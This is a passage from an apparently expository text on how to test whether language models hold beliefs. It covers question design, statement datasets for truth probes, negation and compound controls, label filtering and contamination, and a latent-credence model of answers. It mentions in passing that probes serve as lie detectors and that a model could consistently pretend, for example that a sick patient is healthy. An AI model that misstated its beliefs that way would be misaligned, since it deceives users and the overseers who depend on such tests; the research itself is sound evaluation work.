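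The answer to a test question should matter to something the model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and a belief can't do that if nothing depends on it. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* also includes the statement that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. A model may well believe this, but it is hard to think of a task outside quizzes that would go worse if it didn't. The expansion of freezing water affects advice about pipes, bottles and roads, so the tester can check for that belief in many more tasks.

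Test questions should also have no shortcut to the right answer, such as copying, association, repeating a memorised reply or giving the same answer every time. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' answers fit together by using sets of statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepts the first two scores 1 if it also accepts the third, and 0 if it rejects it. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore score as perfectly coherent. Ward and colleagues also measure accuracy, but this exposes such a program only if the right answer is often "no". The tester should therefore include questions whose right answer is "no", such as whether blackbirds have gills.

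These criteria conflict. When a fact appears more often in training text, the tester can be surer that the model had access to it, but the model is also more likely to have memorised the reply. Few questions do well on every criterion, so the tester usually has to add a second question to make up for the first one's weakness. Assessments of eleven candidate questions follow.

| Question | Right answer | Main weakness | Verdict |
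|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it raining?", with no other input | The model can't tell | No access to the answer | Use only to check for overconfidence |
| "Is it raining in Leeds?", after a current report of rain there | Yes | The model can copy it | Pair with a report of dry weather, and ask whether to bring the washing in |
| "Are there any chairs in this photograph?", of an office without chairs | No | The model may read images poorly | Good, because association favours the wrong answer |
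| "My wine glass fell on a stone floor. Did it break?" | Almost certainly | Word association | Pair with a short fall on to a pillow |
| "Do guests take their shoes off at the door?" | It depends on the place and the household | No single answer | Exclude, or name a place and survey people there |
| "Is Paris in France?" | Yes | Memorised reply | Good for checking that a method works at all |
| "Does water expand when it freezes?" | Yes | Memorised reply | Good when an unfamiliar practical task follows |
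| "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" | No | Memorised correction | Useful for separating truth from popular opinion |
| "Can you search the web in this conversation?" | It depends on the tools, which the tester controls | Stock reply | Ask with and without the tool |
| "Is Keynesian economics broadly correct?" | Economists disagree | No agreed answer and several readings | Exclude |
| "Is the number of stars in the Milky Way even?" | Nobody knows | No access to the answer | Exclude from accuracy tests, and use to check for overconfidence |

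### Questions the model has no way to answer

No evidence favours either answer to the question about the stars, so a sensible credence is 0.5. A probe that returns 0.97 for "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" may be responding to the confident form of the sentence. The question about rain is less clear-cut, because location is informative even to a model that can't observe the weather. It rains more often in Bergen than in Cairo, so a credence well away from 0.5 may be reasonable if the model has information about where the user is.

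*Network Topology Does Not Matter* also includes 15 uncertain statements. One is that the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script, is written in a real, meaningful language, and another is that average life expectancy worldwide will exceed 80 years by 2060. These are poorer checks than the stars example because some evidence bears on each of them, so a model that leans one way isn't necessarily overconfident.

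Passing such a check proves little by itself, because a probe that has learned nothing might also return 0.5, and "nobody knows" can be a memorised reply. The tester also has to let the model decline to answer, because a model given only the options "yes" and "no" will output one of them whatever its credence is.

### Measuring common sense

No reference work lists the correct answers to questions about everyday regularities, so test writers often rely on their own judgement. This is risky because people misjudge how widely others share their views. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, participants tended to expect about two-thirds of the others to agree with them, whether the actual share was close to zero or close to 80%.

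Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured agreement instead. *Commonsensicality*, from their laboratory, CSSLab, describes the method. They used ratings from 2,046 people, who each judged 50 claims from a collection of 4,407. Participants said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most others would. By this measure, a claim is common sense to the extent that people agree about it and know that they agree.

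Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, later applied the same approach to language models. Their example of how to score a claim is "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 (86%) agreed and 21 (95%) expected most others to agree. The consensus score is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote, so here it is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5) ≈ 0.73. The awareness score is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view, 0.95. The claim's overall score is the geometric average of the two:

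√(0.73 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83

By the same calculation, "Eighty percent of success is showing up" has a consensus score of only 0.14, because 12 of 21 people agreed with it.

Plain factual claims make the best starting points. Nguyen and colleagues found that facts such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church" scored 9.4 percentage points higher on average than opinions such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Claims about the physical world also scored higher than claims about social life, and literal claims scored higher than figures of speech. When Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who agreed on a whole set of claims, most of the groups they found contained few people or shared few claims. People therefore share scattered plain claims more than a large common set, so a tester should check agreement on each claim separately.

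The labels in an existing test need checking. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of common-sense tests in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the labels. The number of raters also matters, because even when all 23 raters agree (the average number per claim in Nguyen and colleagues' data), about one person in eight in the wider population could still disagree. The raters also have to come from the right population. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India 515 questions about everyday life, and the answers matched across all five regions for only 39.4% of them.

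A model can disagree with most people without being wrong. Nguyen and colleagues scored 35 models as if they were survey respondents, and 25 scored below the median person. This is poor evidence that the models lacked true beliefs about everyday life, because 2,805 of the 4,407 statements were opinions. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, lost credit for disagreeing with the saying about showing up, though nearly half the people also disagreed with it. To be useful for attributing beliefs, a common-sense statement needs both high agreement and an independent reason to think it true.

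Asking a model what most people think is useful in its own right. The models usually gave the same answer to this question as to the one about their own view, but the two answers differed in about 10% of cases, mostly for aphorisms. A tester can ask both questions about a popular myth, where a well-informed respondent should answer them differently.

### Separating truth from popular opinion

Questions with the most certain answers, like the one about Paris, can't separate truth from popular opinion. Choosing questions for high agreement makes this worse because it guarantees that popular opinion matches the answer key. To tell the two apart, the tester needs falsehoods that many people accept and truths that many people reject.

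Popular falsehoods are easy to find. Participants in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) gave an average rating of 85 out of 100 to the claim that people learn best when information comes in their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory. The researchers class the claim as a misconception. A model that tracks popular opinion should accept the claim, and one that tracks the truth should reject it.

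Truths that people reject are harder to find, partly because a wrong answer may be only a guess. In Gapminder's *Thirty years ago, 56% of the world's population lived in low-income countries*, 37% of 12,000 respondents chose the right figure for the share today, hardly better than chance, and many of the rest may have had no firm view. Such figures also change from year to year, so the question needs a date. A surprising fact may also be widely repeated. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* includes the statement that octopuses have three hearts, which may be news to many people but is a staple of trivia pages, so a model that tracked what people often write would get it right.

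*TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, uses popular falsehoods. It contains 817 questions, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Large models such as GPT-3 did worse than smaller ones, which *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post from the TruthfulQA team, attributes to their being better at modelling the errors in their training text. A system that tracks what people write would be expected to show this pattern, so the questions could separate popular error from truth, at least for the models of 2021. The pattern has since reversed, and the most capable models are now often the most truthful on the test. They may have become better at tracking the truth, or they may have read more corrections of these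 particular myths.

Models can also use shortcuts to answer misconception questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA using only the answer options. One weakness was that several wrong options could be paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was likely to be right. To fix this, a revised version offers one right and one wrong answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which suggests that they hadn't been exploiting the old weakness much.

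Surface features still help identify the true answer in the two-answer version. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only six such features, including length, hedging and negation. Without seeing the question, it picks the true answer with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation is the most informative feature, since it opens 25% of the true answers but only 6% of the false ones. This is hard to avoid with questions about myths, because the natural truthful reply to "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" is "No". The researchers removed the pairs in which these features most gave away the answer, and the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 476 pairs fell to 52.2%.

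If a test's answer key marks every statement false, a model can get a perfect score by always answering "false". *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) has this problem. It asked four models whether each of 50 statements about psychology was true, and its key marks all 50 false. With neutral wording, the models accepted between 8% and 24% of the statements, well below the human rates of 51% and 63% that the paper uses for comparison. Some of the key is also debatable. A well-informed person could accept "Intelligence tests are biased against certain groups" or "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" on a reasonable reading. The model with the highest rate accepted only 12 statements, so a few doubtful items could account for much of its apparent gullibility. Adding "I truly believe" before a statement also tended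 to raise acceptance, which is a reason to keep the wording neutral.

Old scientific errors provide another way to separate opinion from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) sorts statements by whether they are true today and whether a historical figure would have accepted them. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light waves. The researchers trained one probe on truth and another to separate falsehoods the figure would have accepted from falsehoods the figure would have rejected. The second probe was 95.2% accurate, but its direction in the model's activations was almost unrelated to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The truth probe gave similarly low average scores to falsehoods that people of the time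 believed (−1.10) and those they didn't (−0.97), compared with +0.41 for truths accepted then and now.

This is good evidence that the truth probe wasn't tracking past opinion. It is weaker evidence about whether the probe tracks present opinion, because the truth labels follow the modern consensus. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the statements. It was told to use superseded theories in one group and allowed to include invented historical events in the other, so some of the 95.2% accuracy could come from differences in the kind of claim.

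None of these items can separate truth from expert opinion. A tester knows that learning styles are a myth because researchers have studied them, so a model that tracked expert consensus would match the answer key perfectly. A newly created input avoids this problem. Suppose a tester photographs three red cups and one blue cup on a table, and asks what colour most of the cups are. No expert has an opinion about these cups, and no textbook mentions them. The tester can then add a caption describing most of them as green, so that copying the text gives the wrong answer. If the model still answers "red", and later orders a red cup when the user asks for one to match most of the set, neither common opinion nor the caption can explain its behaviour.

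## How sets of true and false statements are built

Training a probe takes hundreds or thousands of labelled statements, which researchers usually generate from tables of facts. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) needed statements that were clearly true or false, about facts that had probably appeared in the model's training data. They also needed several separate topics, to train a probe on some and test it on another. They found no suitable set, so they built one of 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science.

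Several later sets reuse or extend this one. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote new sets with tighter controls and joined statements with "and" and "or". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) put each of six topics from the earlier sets into four forms (plain, negated, joined with "and", and joined with "or"), which made 24 matching sets.

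### Turning a table into statements

The tester starts with a domain whose facts have already been checked and put in a table. Azaria and Mitchell's table of elements had a row for hydrogen that listed properties such as its atomic number, symbol and standard state. Filling in the template "The atomic number of [element] is [number]" from that row gives a true statement. To make the matching false statement, they took the number from another row at random, which produced "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two rows had the same value, they drew again.

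A template gives true and false statements the same grammar and nearly the same length, so the probe can't use surface cues like those that revealed answers in TruthfulQA. Templates can also produce odd English ("The llama has a diet of herbivore") and absurd falsehoods. One false statement in the animal set is that the whale has a tubular snout and is good at digging up termites, which a model could find unlikely while knowing very little about whales. "Riga is in Estonia" is a better test than "Riga is in Peru", because Riga and Estonia often appear in the same texts. But a model is also more likely to be wrong about it, in which case the label doesn't match what the model believes.

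Marks and Tegmark chose easy facts. For their city statements, they excluded city-states and kept only cities with more than 500,000 people, in widely recognised countries, with names that were unique on the list. For a set of Spanish words and their English meanings, Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the list and deleted words with more than one good translation.

Each city gave one true statement and one false one, so half the statements were true. Even with this balance, individual words can still predict the label. Suppose a list has 1,000 cities in 50 countries, and 300 of the cities are in China. If the tester chooses among the wrong countries with equal probability, only about 14 false statements will end in "China", compared with 300 true ones. A probe that answered "true" whenever it detected the word "China" would be right on about 95% of the statements ending in that word. Marks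 and Tegmark instead drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true statements. In the example, a little over 200 false statements would then end in "China", and the same probe would be right on just under 60% of the statements ending in that word. Its accuracy would still be above 50% because a Chinese city can't have China as its wrong country. Azaria and Mitchell's method of borrowing from a random row has the same effect, since common values fill more rows.

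Activations carry information about individual words. When Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the last word of each statement, the statements sometimes grouped mainly by that word, so those ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false. Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop instead.

### Negated sentences

A set of plain statements can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects word association. For example, a probe that returns "true" whenever a city and a country often appear together in text could correctly label plain statements about where cities are, even though it ignores every other word.

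| Statement | Right label | Detector's output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | False | False | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | False | True | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | False | No |

The detector scores 100% on the affirmative sentences, 0% on the negated ones and 50% overall. A tester who used only affirmative sentences would conclude that it was perfect.

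Language models contain the information that such a detector would need. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model, gave to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish words, it was 0.95, and −0.89 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country.

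Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes had the same weakness. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about other topics, using activations from three of the later layers of LLaMA 30b, and kept the best of ten at each layer. These probes classified 81–83% of the science facts correctly. When they negated the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

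They then made the task easier by adding the affirmative science facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The probes still classified only 53–60% of the negated versions of those science facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

That conclusion is convincing for these probes, but the result doesn't show that the model lacks a more general representation of truth. Negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data for the second test, which included about 16,000 affirmative sentences, so a probe could do very well in training while getting most of the negated ones wrong. The probes also weren't simply detecting association, because a probe that ignored "not" and scored 82% on the affirmative facts should score about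 18% on their negations, well below the 37–41% that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this in-between result. They model the activations for a statement as

activations ≈ topic average + *τ* · **t**_G + *τ* · *p* · **t**_P

Here *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True statements are always higher than false ones along the general truth direction, **t**_G. Along **t**_P, true statements are higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. In a set of affirmative statements *p* is always 1, so positions along the two directions change together and a probe learns a mixture of them. A researcher can estimate each direction separately by using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of the training data, **t**_G classified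 both kinds of statement well, while **t**_P did well on affirmative statements and scored near zero on negated ones, like the detector in the table. This pattern doesn't show that **t**_P represents association, since other features could produce it.

Adding "not" to a statement does not always reverse its truth value. It does for "Paris is in France", but "Some metals are liquid at room temperature" and "Some metals are not liquid at room temperature" are both true. A program that negates sentences and flips their labels would wrongly label the second metals sentence false. Templates about named cities or elements avoid this problem, but negations of varied science facts need to be checked one by one.

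A probe can also learn to detect the word "not" instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tried a method that trains a probe without labels by looking for values that are opposite for a statement and its negation. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. About half the sentences in each group were true, so this mistake showed up as an accuracy of only 55%.

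Balancing a set reveals this kind of failure but doesn't prevent it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, added one random word to half of their prompts about film reviews and a different one to the rest. Probes trained without labels mostly detected which random word was present. They scored 53% on whether the review was positive, while a probe trained with labels scored 94%.

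### Compound sentences

Statements joined by "and" or "or" let a tester check part of the coherence condition, that a method which works on simple claims should also work on their combinations. They need different proportions of true parts from simple statements. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. If each part is true half the time, the whole is true only ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time, and a probe that always answers "false" scores 75%. To make the whole true half the time, each part must be true with a probability *p* such that

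*p*² = ½, so *p* = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

"A or B" is false only if both parts are false. Each part must therefore be false with probability 1/√2, which makes it true with probability

1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29

Marks and Tegmark used these figures and drew the two parts independently, so the truth of one part gives no information about the other.

This method makes some "or" sentences ambiguous, because both parts are true in about 9% of them, which is about 17% of those labelled true. In ordinary English, "either A or B" often means that only one part is true, so a model could reasonably reject these sentences. Bürger and colleagues avoided the problem for five of their six topics by using sentences whose parts are never both true. A typical sentence says that Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. One of the two countries is right in half of the sentences, and neither is right in the other half.

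Balanced compounds still allow a shortcut. A probe that responds only to the last part of an "and" sentence, and always classifies that part correctly, will be right whenever the last part is false (29% of the time) and whenever both parts are true (50%), or 79% of the time in total. The same calculation gives 79% for Marks and Tegmark's "or" sentences and 75% for the Malacca design. A tester should compare a probe's score on compounds with these figures as well as with 50%. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on affirmative and negated statements averaged 75% on statement types that weren't in its training data. That is clearly better than guessing, but a probe could score as high without detecting how the two parts of a compound combine.

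### Splitting and checking

The statements used to test a probe should not be too similar to those it trained on. If "Riga is in Latvia" is in the training data, a probe may do well on "Riga is not in Latvia" because it has memorised something about that pair of names. The tester should therefore keep all statements about a pair together, in either the training data or the test data. Holding out a whole topic is stricter, but it works only if the topics don't overlap. Levinstein and Herrmann used an extra set of 10,000 statements about capitals, on which their probes scored 97%. They note that some of that accuracy comes from the set's considerable overlap with the one about cities.

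Someone also has to read the statements, especially if a machine wrote them. Azaria and Mitchell had ChatGPT supply well-known scientific facts and then write the opposite of each one. Two people checked the results, and the researchers removed 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned. Some doubtful items remained, such as the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is labeled true although scientists often count more.

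A language model that writes test items can introduce its own mistakes, and its true and false sentences may differ in style. Training a classifier on the text, without the activations of the model under study, can help detect these differences in style. Azaria and Mitchell did something similar, training the same kind of classifier they used on activations on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Its accuracy averaged 54% on held-out topics, so the sentences probably contained few stylistic cues that carried over between topics. The check could still have missed cues specific to one topic.

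Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT-6.7b, one of the models they studied, write statements. They gave it a true statement from outside the main set and had it write the next sentence, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes. Sentences like these are closer to what a lie detector would have to judge in practice, but the tester gives up control over their subject and wording and has to label each one afterwards.

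Labelling statements as true or false can be difficult. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommonClaim, a dataset of 20,000 statements generated by GPT-3 from prompts such as "A weird fact:". Two people labelled each statement as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. "The child of identical twins is also a twin" counts as false, and "Rainforests are amazing places" as neither. The two labels matched for only 60.5% of the statements, and for 11.7% one person chose "true" and the other "false".

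Marks and Tegmark made a smaller version of CommonClaim for testing probes. They kept statements that both labellers had marked as true or both had marked as false, then removed surplus true ones, which left 4,450 statements. At least one of these is still ambiguous: "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labelled true, which is correct in botany but not in everyday cooking. The labels also can't separate truth from popular opinion, because Casper and colleagues told the labellers to judge what a typical person would know. CommonClaim is still useful for checking whether a probe works on varied sentences.

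### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most work on truth probes rests on three mistaken assumptions:

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale.** A probe built on this assumption has to place every statement somewhere between "true" and "false", even if the model has no information about it.
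- **The tester's labels match what the model knows.** A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model that never met the name in training may have no view.
- **The last word or the full stop carries the signal.** In "Boston is in the US.", the model may register whether the statement is true before the full stop, and needn't carry that information forward.

Three sets built for one study contain a total of 22,655 statements. One set is about which countries cities are in, another is about which conditions drugs treat, and the last is about the meanings of words. Each set has affirmative and negated statements labelled true, false or neither.

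The statements labelled "neither" use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago." To make the names, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad broke real names into short runs of letters, counted how often each run followed another, and generated new names with the same patterns. They then removed names that already existed. Of 500 invented cities, 310 remained after a search of a geographical database, and 219 after a Google search that also removed near matches. They invented and checked the names because a model's training data could mention a real but obscure town, but is very unlikely to mention Staakess.

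The drug statements are probably less reliable than the others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took each drug's uses from the first sentence of its entry in a medical database. They then paired the drug with a condition that shared no words with those uses and labelled the statement false. If a later sentence of the entry mentioned that condition, the label would be wrong.

The tests covered 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained with only the labels "true" and "false" could abstain, which counted as "neither", but they often confidently labelled statements about invented things true or false. They also transferred poorly from one set of statements to another. When asked directly, the models overused one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often. That isn't obviously a mistake for statements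 about Staakess, an invented city, since someone might sensibly reject a statement about a place that doesn't exist.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, uses the activations at every word and gives separate scores for "true", "false" and "neither". It transferred best between the sets. The researchers also shifted the models' activations along each probe's truth direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for a simple probe based on the difference between average activations.

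The results are a good reason to include a "neither" class, because without it a tester wouldn't see how confidently a probe can label nonsense. They are weaker evidence about how models represent truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and took this to mean that the two don't lie on a single scale. But the way they trained the probe could produce this result by itself.

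Suppose activations varied in only two ways, by truth (1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for neither) and by the familiarity of the names (1 for real and 0 for invented). True statements would be at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and those about invented things at (0, 0). The direction that best separates true statements from all the others is (1, 1), and the one that best separates false statements is (−1, 1). These two directions are perpendicular, even though truth varies along a single dimension in the example.

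A probe could identify the "neither" statements from their unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in for missing knowledge and need further validation. One way to check whether a probe relies on the names would be to add statements about familiar things that nobody can settle, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even."

### Matching the labels to the model's beliefs

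Keeping only the statements that a model already classifies correctly brings the labels closer to its beliefs. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) had several chat models label Bürger and colleagues' statements "True" or "False". The table gives the share that each of four models labelled correctly; this filtering would remove the rest.

| Model | Affirmative | Negated | "And" | "Or" | CommonClaim |
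|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 97% | 93% | 95% | 56% | 77% |
| Mistral3-7B | 97% | 91% | 85% | 85% | 77% |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 98% | 97% | 97% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2-72B | 99% | 98% | 97% | 72% | 87% |

For LLaMA3.1-8B, filtering would hardly change the set of affirmative statements, but it would remove 44% of the "or" sentences and about 1,000 items from CommonClaim. The model would have answered many of the remaining "or" sentences correctly by luck. Repeating each question helps if the model guesses at random, because five random guesses are all correct only one time in 32. But it doesn't correct for a fixed habit, such as always answering "true", which would remove every false statement from the filtered set. The tester therefore has to balance the true and false labels again after filtering.

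Filtering keeps only statements the model answers correctly, so a probe that has only learned to predict the model's answer would give the same results on them as a probe that tracks truth. Testing on the discarded statements could distinguish the two. Those statements may also include cases where the model said something it didn't believe, which a lie detector is supposed to find.

A reasonable compromise is to train the probe on the filtered statements and use the rest to test whether it matches the facts or the model's answers. Neither result establishes what the model believes, but a probe that matches the facts is not just predicting the model's answers. The tester can also select statements without using the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark's population limit does this by making it likely that a model knows where a city is, while still allowing the tester to find that it doesn't.

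Contamination, where the test itself appears in a model's training text, can also make labels a poor guide to the model's beliefs. The tester wants the training text to include the relevant facts, but not the test. A model trained on a published list that labels "The city of Baghdad is in China" as false could reproduce that label without using any other information about Baghdad. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built new sets partly because some existing tests may already be in training data. Their sets are now public too, so later models may train on them.

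Templates make it fairly easy to replace published statements about real places and things. A tester can draw new cities and new wrong countries, then compare the model's scores on the published and new statements. A much lower score on the new statements would suggest that the model had memorised the published ones. Invented names such as Staakess need replacing more urgently, because they are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on the published list.

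## Whether answers to differently worded questions point to one belief

Anyone who can't read a model's activations, which is usual with commercial models, has to rely on its outputs. A single answer is weak evidence of belief because it could also come from a memorised reply, a trained habit of agreeing with the user, the order of the options or random token sampling. Repeating the question in the same words only helps rule out random sampling. Rewording it changes some of the other influences but still asks about the same fact, so those influences are less likely to explain an answer that stays the same across many rewordings.

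Ward and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Under this definition, a model believes a claim if, when asked about it directly, it consistently outputs that claim or text that fits it. They warn that question answering gives only limited evidence of belief and that consistency there may not extend to other settings. Paraphrases could also trigger the same memorised correction, as with "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" and "Does nine-tenths of the brain sit idle?"

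Questions that call for different kinds of response are a harder test. If a model believes a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease, it should give roughly that figure when asked for the probability, recommend screening if a 20% risk is enough to justify it, and accept a bet at good odds that the patient has the disease.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions, then tested whether a nearly rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could have made those decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder treat a stated probability as only one noisy sign of the belief. They represent the belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1, estimate it from some of a model's answers, and use it to predict the others.

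The test cases come from three domains, with 500 from each. In the first, the model reads details about a patient, such as age, weight and medical history, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials from a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

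For every case, the model answered 16 prompts in separate conversations. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a choice among five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions, using four probability thresholds that were each expressed in three ways. The threshold of 33.3% looks like this for the kidney patients:

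| Wording | With a credence of 0.4 | With a credence of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the chance of disease is at least 33.3% | 0.4 is above the threshold, so screen | 0.25 is below it, so don't screen |
| Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | Expected cost is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 without screening and 0.6 with it, so screen | 0.5 without screening and 0.75 with it, so don't screen |
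| A bet gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not | Expected gain is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so accept | 2 × 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.25, so decline |

All three switch at a credence of one third, where the expected losses are equal and the bet breaks even. A bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 has a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1), so the other thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5% correspond to gains of 4, 9 and 19 points.

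Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. They assume that the model's stated probability varies around *z*, following a distribution whose average is *z*:

stated probability ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*)

The larger *φ* is, the closer the stated figures stay to *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, they use

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*), with *β* > 0

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The equation says that the chance of a "yes" rises with *z*. *β* sets how sharply it rises, and *α* and *β* together set the point at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If *β* is 2 and *α* is 1.39, for example, the odds of a "yes" are four times the square of the odds given by *z*. The chance of a "yes" is then 20% when *z* is 0.2, 50% when *z* is one third, and 80% when *z* is 0.5, which is a noisy version of the 33.3% rule. A similar equation covers the two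 multiple-choice questions about likelihood.

The main assumption is that the 16 answers about a patient vary independently once *z* is fixed, so *z* must account for any relationship between them. If a model's decisions about bets were unrelated to its stated probabilities, no choice of *z* would make it possible to predict one from the other.

### How well the number predicted new answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations to each of nine models on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood questions alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values.

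The most capable models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. A version with two hidden numbers per case predicted almost no better, so a single number captured nearly everything the answers had in common.

Fitting a separate *α* and *β* for each prompt is lenient, because the equations can still fit a model that outputs 60% whenever it bets as if the chance were 30%. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter test in which all the wordings shared the same *α* and *β*, and only the stated threshold differed. They fitted this version on two of the three wordings and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three domains. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, with AUROCs close to 1 in the main version of the test, but predictions for weaker models became much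 worse.

The points at which models switched from "no" to "yes" show a similar difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models the paper compares in detail, came closest to switching at the threshold it was given. Weaker models switched at different points for equivalent wordings, and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to recommend the same action in other terms. This needn't mean they lacked a degree of belief, since a cautious person might also refuse a bet that breaks even on average.

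Asking for a numerical probability was a good way to measure *z*. For the best models, that answer alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the other answers achieved together. It was a much poorer summary for weak models, so anyone testing them should also ask about decisions. Bets seem to be the worst single question for weak models, because the answer also depends on how the model treats risk.

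This is good evidence that capable models' answers depend on something like a degree of belief about the case. But a spreadsheet that estimated kidney risk from age and weight, then applied the stated threshold, would also give perfectly coherent answers. In a blog post on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder acknowledges that predictable behaviour isn't enough for belief and says it should also fit what a rational agent would believe and do. The spreadsheet meets much of that standard within its one task. An interpretationist, who attributes whatever beliefs make best sense of behaviour, could accept that it has a very thin kind of belief. Others would want to see the model use its estimate in tasks less like the original, such as explaining the risk to the patient's family or planning follow-up appointments.

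The test also can't distinguish belief from consistent pretence. A model that consistently pretended a sick patient was healthy would receive a low *z*. Pretence is unlikely here because none of the 16 prompts gave the model a reason to mislead anyone, but the results don't show what would happen if a prompt did.

The method needs questions whose answers the model is unsure of. A capable model asked "Is Paris in France?" should give a probability near 1 and say "yes" at every threshold, so there would be no variation to predict. Even when the model is unsure, it should give the same twelve answers whether its credence is 0.4 or 0.9, because all the stated thresholds are at or below 33.3%. Adding thresholds of 50%, 80% and 95% would help a tester distinguish those credences.

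### Breaking the rules of probability

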